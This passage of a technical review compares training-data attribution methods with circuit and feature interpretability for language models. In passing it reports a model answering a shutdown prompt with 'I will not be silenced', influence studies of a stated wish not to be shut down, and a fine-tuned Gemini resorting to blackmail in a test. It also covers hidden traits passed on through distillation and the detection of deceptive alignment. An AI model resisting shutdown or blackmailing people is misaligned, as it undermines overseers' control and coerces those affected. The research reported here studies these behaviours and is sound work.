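The scores don't fall as the models grow, but they are low at every size. LoGra is barely better than text embeddings on the three smaller models and slightly worse on the largest, even though the embeddings use no information about the model. Training noise may account for some of this.

STRIDE avoids training gradients. For each of many overlapping subsets of the data, it learns a small adjustment that makes the finished model better at predicting that subset and leaves its other predictions mostly unchanged. It then records how each adjustment changes the loss on the query, and looks for a short list of training examples that would explain the pattern of changes. This took 9.9 hours on one GPU for the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. But STRIDE learns the adjustments from the text of each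 subset, not from models retrained on it, so they only imitate retraining.

STRIDE's top results can also be hard to interpret. When OLMo-2-7B responded to a prompt about being shut down with "I will not be silenced", the document STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice for federal contractors on US government shutdowns. Reading the document can't show whether the model drew on such text or STRIDE just matched the word "shutdown".

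MAGIC instead differentiates through the actual training run. Each update depends on the previous parameters and the current batch, so the chain rule can carry the gradient of the query's loss backwards through every update. This gives the exact rate at which the query's final loss would change if one example counted slightly less. In plain gradient descent with one parameter, each update multiplies a small earlier shift in that parameter by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the current curvature. With η = 0.1, the shift shrinks by 40% per step if h = 4 and grows by 40% if h = −4.

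Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how far back this calculation can go. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the arithmetic data. On an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the run's 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, about 10³⁸. As a result, 45% of the scores were not finite numbers.

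Capping the gradient's size fixed the overflow but not the accuracy. The LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero with only 12 subsets per seed.

MAGIC was very accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. A plain dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same tests. But in the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the window to 400 steps. They also changed the batch size, so the longer window may not be the only reason.

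*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why long runs are difficult. Methods that follow the training run approximate each update with a straight line, and the errors build up over the remaining steps. Higher learning rates make each error larger. Many earlier methods also assumed plain gradient descent, although most language models are trained with the AdamW optimiser. For GPT-2 trained further on a small corpus, modelling AdamW correctly raised the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects of leaving an example out of one update from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in fine-tuning, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Pretraining combines high learning rates with very long runs, so it is about the worst case for these methods.

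Even the accurate rankings apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser and scored the same blocks of text again, the correlation between the rankings was at most 0.09. This may not be a problem for someone investigating a particular model, but a developer can't assume that the documents that mattered most in one run will matter in the next.

A different kind of test checks whether the top results have a property that the model demonstrably learned from the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained matching models without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the test items that the full-data model got right and its match got wrong. For each item, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced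 the correct version than an incorrect one.

The share of the top ten that had the relevant property reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed and scored a sample of 5 million sentences, so these figures may not hold for a full corpus.

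The scores may be accurate despite the low figure for facts. Among models trained on Wikipedia, removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, from 20.5%. The model must have been getting most of its correct answers in some other way, and two thirds of the top results mentioned only one of the two names. But about a fifth of the results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which look like artefacts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to scaling gradients to length 1. This step keeps long passages from dominating TrackStar's rankings, but it can evidently give too much weight to very short ones.

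### Single documents or groups of documents

Ranking individual documents is most useful if a few of them account for most of the effect. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a search of 10 million sequences, the top 1% is 100,000, so a list of the ten highest-ranked would leave out most of the positive influence.

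This is a problem for STRIDE, which assumes that few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues calculate that about 617 subsets are enough to find 50 influential examples among 11.4 million. Their largest experiment used 1,000 subsets. If 1% of the examples mattered, the same formula would give about 525,000 subsets.

Attribution looks more reliable for groups of data than for individual blocks. Lee and colleagues' rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over between runs, but the types of data that ranked highly did. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the corpus. After the worked examples were deleted for part of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. It still solved 126 after the arithmetic facts were deleted.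 The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to set out an answer.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to score a sample of OLMo3-7B's pretraining data against tests of social reasoning, science and maths. They found the scores of individual documents too noisy, so they pooled the scores by region of the corpus. Literature was the category most closely tied to social reasoning. Matlin also worked on *MathaMAGICal*, so the two results are not fully independent.

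To check this, they made the model "unlearn" selected documents through further training. HCAI-Lab, which released the resulting models, says the 2,000 most influential documents in a topic were compared with random documents from the same topic. According to Ai2, unlearning the most influential literature documents lowered the model's score on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, more than unlearning random literature documents did. A general loss of literature therefore can't fully explain the result. But unlearning changes a finished model and may not have the same effect as leaving the documents out of pretraining.

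Removing groups of documents doesn't always work, either. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports attempts to prevent broad behaviours by removing the fine-tuning examples that several attribution methods linked to those behaviours. This often did worse than removing examples at random.

It is also possible that no single document matters much in a large enough corpus. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this for image generators. They built each generator from many components trained on different slices of the data, so they could get the exact result of removing an image by switching off every component trained on it. For each generated picture, they measured the largest change that any one removal could cause. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the results for 24 such generators, trained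 on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The largest possible change shrank steadily as the training set grew. Often, removing any one image, or even everything by one artist, made no difference to the picture. The pattern also held in a smaller check, for which Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models.

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data changes nothing, it did not affect the output. This doesn't follow when the data contain substitutes, such as several documents that state the same fact, because removing all of them together might still change the output. Dai and Gifford partly address this by removing whole collections, though substitutes can also come from different artists. Whether the same decline occurs in language models is still unknown.

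## How does this record compare with that of circuit and feature methods?

Mechanistic interpretability explains an output by the computations inside the model, rather than by the documents the model learned from. Researchers have applied it to production models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the compute it requires depends much less on the size of the pretraining corpus. But current methods leave a large part of the model's computation unexplained, and on their own they can't identify the training data that led to it.

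### Extracting features and tracing circuits

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely has one clear meaning, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, which are directions that each stand for one interpretable concept. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version.

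1. Multiply the activations by a matrix to get a score for each feature. There are far more features than activations.
2. Set every score below a learned threshold to zero. The aim is to leave only 10 to 150 active features.
3. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, and add up the results to reconstruct the activations.
4. Train the SAE to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features.

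Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could combine (1, 0) and (0, 1) with scores of 3 and 4, or use (0.6, 0.8) alone with a score of 5. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty favours the single feature.

Researchers label a feature by reading texts on which it is active, and the labels are often too broad. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" must have stood for something narrower.

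An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how the model computes one layer's features from those of earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues trace these steps with an attribution graph, which shows how features affected each other and the output on a single prompt.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but it imitates what the model's MLP layers compute. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
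2. Run the model on the prompt. Record which features are active and how far the transcoder's output is from the real MLP output. These differences enter the graph as "error nodes", which have no explanation.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then simply the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.
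5. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the real model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained three main paths to this output, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features for producing that word's first letter.

Analyzing a new prompt requires no further training, but someone has to interpret its graph. Even after step 4, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

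### How far these methods have scaled

Early circuit analysis used small models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, a task the 7-billion-parameter version could not do. The analysis required no extra training, only running the model on sample prompts and measuring how much each component raised the score of the correct letter.

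Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of these components from one prompt into another, the model mostly gave the correct answer to the first prompt.

Explaining what the components do was harder. The most important heads seemed to identify "the nth item in a list", and a much simplified version of them worked as well as the original on questions labelled A to D. With random letters as labels, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The study also didn't cover how the model determines which answer is correct.

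In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for GPT-4. McDougall and colleagues note that this work focused on single layers, so it could not trace a computation through the model.

Training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute and storage. For its first Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B took, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. That is about twice the storage estimated above for a gradient index of 15 trillion tokens (11 petabytes), but the activations are needed only during SAE training, while the index must be kept for as long as anyone wants to search it.

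In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Their largest transcoder for it had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%.

These percentages understate how much is missing. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was harder because they had left out prompts with very predictable continuations, but small errors also build up from layer to layer. Attribution graphs avoid this build-up by adding the error nodes, which leave part of the computation unexplained.

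On some prompts, the graphs leave the part that matters unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can also miss how the model chose an answer. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the letter B leading to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this and call the graphs "essentially useless" for them.

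*Gemma Scope 2* has the widest coverage of any of these projects. Google DeepMind (2025) released it in December 2025 for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and single-layer transcoders for every layer, but cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models. A cross-layer transcoder needs weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its size.

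Cross-layer transcoders may also find the wrong circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a toy model with a known computation. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. A larger transcoder with a lower reconstruction error would not necessarily find the right circuits.

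### Comparing the two records

| | Training-data attribution | Sparse autoencoders | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion parameters on pretraining data (EK-FAC), 70 billion on fine-tuning data (LoRIF) | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet for single layers, 27 billion parameters for every layer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Data needed | The whole corpus for a full search (at most 160 billion tokens so far, with TrackStar) | A sample of text | A sample of text |
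| One-time cost | A gradient pass, which takes about as much compute as pretraining | About 15% of a 9-billion-parameter model's training compute, for the first Gemma Scope | Training a cross-layer transcoder (up to 30 million features for Haiku) |
| Cost per query | A search of the stored gradients, or a new gradient pass if none are stored | One run of the model | Forward and backward passes, then human interpretation |
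| Test of accuracy | Retraining (LDS), or one extra training step (tail-patch) | Reconstruction error, and how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the reconstruction | Suppressing features and checking the effect |
| Known failure | Low LDS for pretraining (at most 0.17 at 1.38 billion parameters) | Missing concepts, and concepts split into narrow features | Unexplained attention patterns, error nodes and possibly false shortcuts |
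| Access required | Weights and training corpus | Weights and some similar text | Weights and some similar text |

The LDS can't be compared with reconstruction error because the LDS concerns models retrained on different data, while reconstruction error concerns the activations of a single finished model. Researchers could not learn which documents mattered from an SAE with no error, or how the model computes its answer from an attribution method with a perfect LDS. McDougall and colleagues say that researchers also don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

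The closest equivalent to the LDS is a test in which Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This correlation is much higher than the LDS of any method in pretraining, but the test is easier because the model's parameters stay the same. The predictions were also much less accurate for effects many layers later.

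Still, researchers can check the explanations from internal methods on a production model, because suppressing a feature takes one extra run. The equivalent check for attribution scores is retraining, which is infeasible at that size.

### Starting from behaviour or from components

In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the EK-FAC work, Grosse (2023) argues for starting with a behaviour and finding the training data behind it. Grosse calls understanding a network's entire computation from the bottom up "a very, very ambitious goal". Influence functions can be applied directly to complex behaviour in large models, such as role-playing or a stated wish not to be shut down.

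Some of these patterns appear only in large models. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* gives the example of a maths problem about selling clips. The text that most influenced the 810-million-parameter model's answer was unrelated but contained the word "clip", while the text that most influenced the 52-billion-parameter model's answer explained the reasoning for a similar problem. The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. The English texts that had influenced the original reply had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest they influenced the translations as much as the original.

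Influence scores can also be useful without a search of the corpus. Grosse's team made up a fact, "The first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and computed how much different made-up training sentences influenced it. Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the sentence had no more influence than the name alone, which suggested that models do not learn a fact in reverse. Other researchers later fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts and found that it did no better than chance when they reversed the order. The scores had predicted the result of a training experiment, though one that used fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

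Lieberum and colleagues argue that examining a model's full internal reasoning could help detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide its real intentions. A list of influential documents might suggest where this tendency came from, but it wouldn't show whether the model is deceiving someone now. Current graphs are far from showing a model's full reasoning, so the argument is about what circuit methods might eventually do.

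Internal methods are also easier for outsiders to use. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the attribution-graph work, and the results are on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Anyone with a model's weights can attempt this, whereas training-data attribution requires the training data, which few developers publish.

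The two approaches have produced matching results on one question. Anthropic concluded from its study of Haiku's circuits that Claude sometimes uses concepts shared between languages, which would explain why English documents influence replies in Korean. The agreement makes both findings more credible because the methods have different weaknesses.

Grosse wants to combine the two approaches by finding the influential documents and then examining which parts of the network they change.

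### Tracing circuits to training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from a known component and look for the training data that produced it. They studied induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Their method modifies the influence function by replacing the query's loss with a measure of how well the head does its job, and by computing the gradients and curvature for only the head's own parameters. It approximates the curvature with EK-FAC.

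Chen and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus was impractical, so they scored only the data from the stretch of training in which the heads form. They then repeated that stretch with up to 10% of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing the highest-scoring examples delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those examples sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect.

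However, the heads eventually became about equally strong in every case, and they continued to develop even when the model learned from only 5% of the examples in a short window. The high-scoring examples therefore affected when the heads formed, but not whether they formed. Many of these examples were repetitive text such as LaTeX, XML or meaningless strings. This fits earlier evidence that types of data matter more than individual documents.

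The useful types may also carry over between model sizes. Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate text with the patterns they had found using the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction-head score of the 160-million-parameter model by 9.8%. Text based on patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model itself raised it by only 2.6%. If this holds for larger models, developers could search for useful data with a small model, which would take much less compute. But Grosse's results suggest that this might not work for abstract behaviour, because different texts influenced the small and large models in that study. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the top results and did not retrain the models.

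Other work combines the approaches to study distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student can pick up traits that no single document shows. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied cases where a teacher is told to prefer something, such as owls, and the student acquires the preference from unrelated text. In two open models, they traced the effect to a single steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations), which reading the training documents would not have revealed.

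The problem also affects production models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned only on example responses. The model was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced both traits largely to the teacher model that had written the responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't know which examples, or which properties of those examples, carry the traits.

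In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested attribution on an artificial version of this problem, using teacher datasets with and without a hidden trait. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the trait without a prior description of it. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model and so less reliable than the study itself, reports that the model was the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and that the traits included a fondness for Ronald Reagan. It also reports that there were 4,000 responses with a hidden trait, each paired with a clean version.

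According to the summary, the trained model mentioned the favoured subject 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced 1% of the responses with their clean versions and trained again. The rate fell to 61% when they chose the responses at random, 54% when a language model chose them, 37% with MAGIC and 31% with a new method based on it. Attribution found influential examples in a 12-billion-parameter model that a reader would miss, and retraining confirmed their effect. But the dataset was tiny and, according to the summary, the methods took a lot of compute and may be difficult to apply to frontier models. Real training data also rarely come with a clean version of every document.
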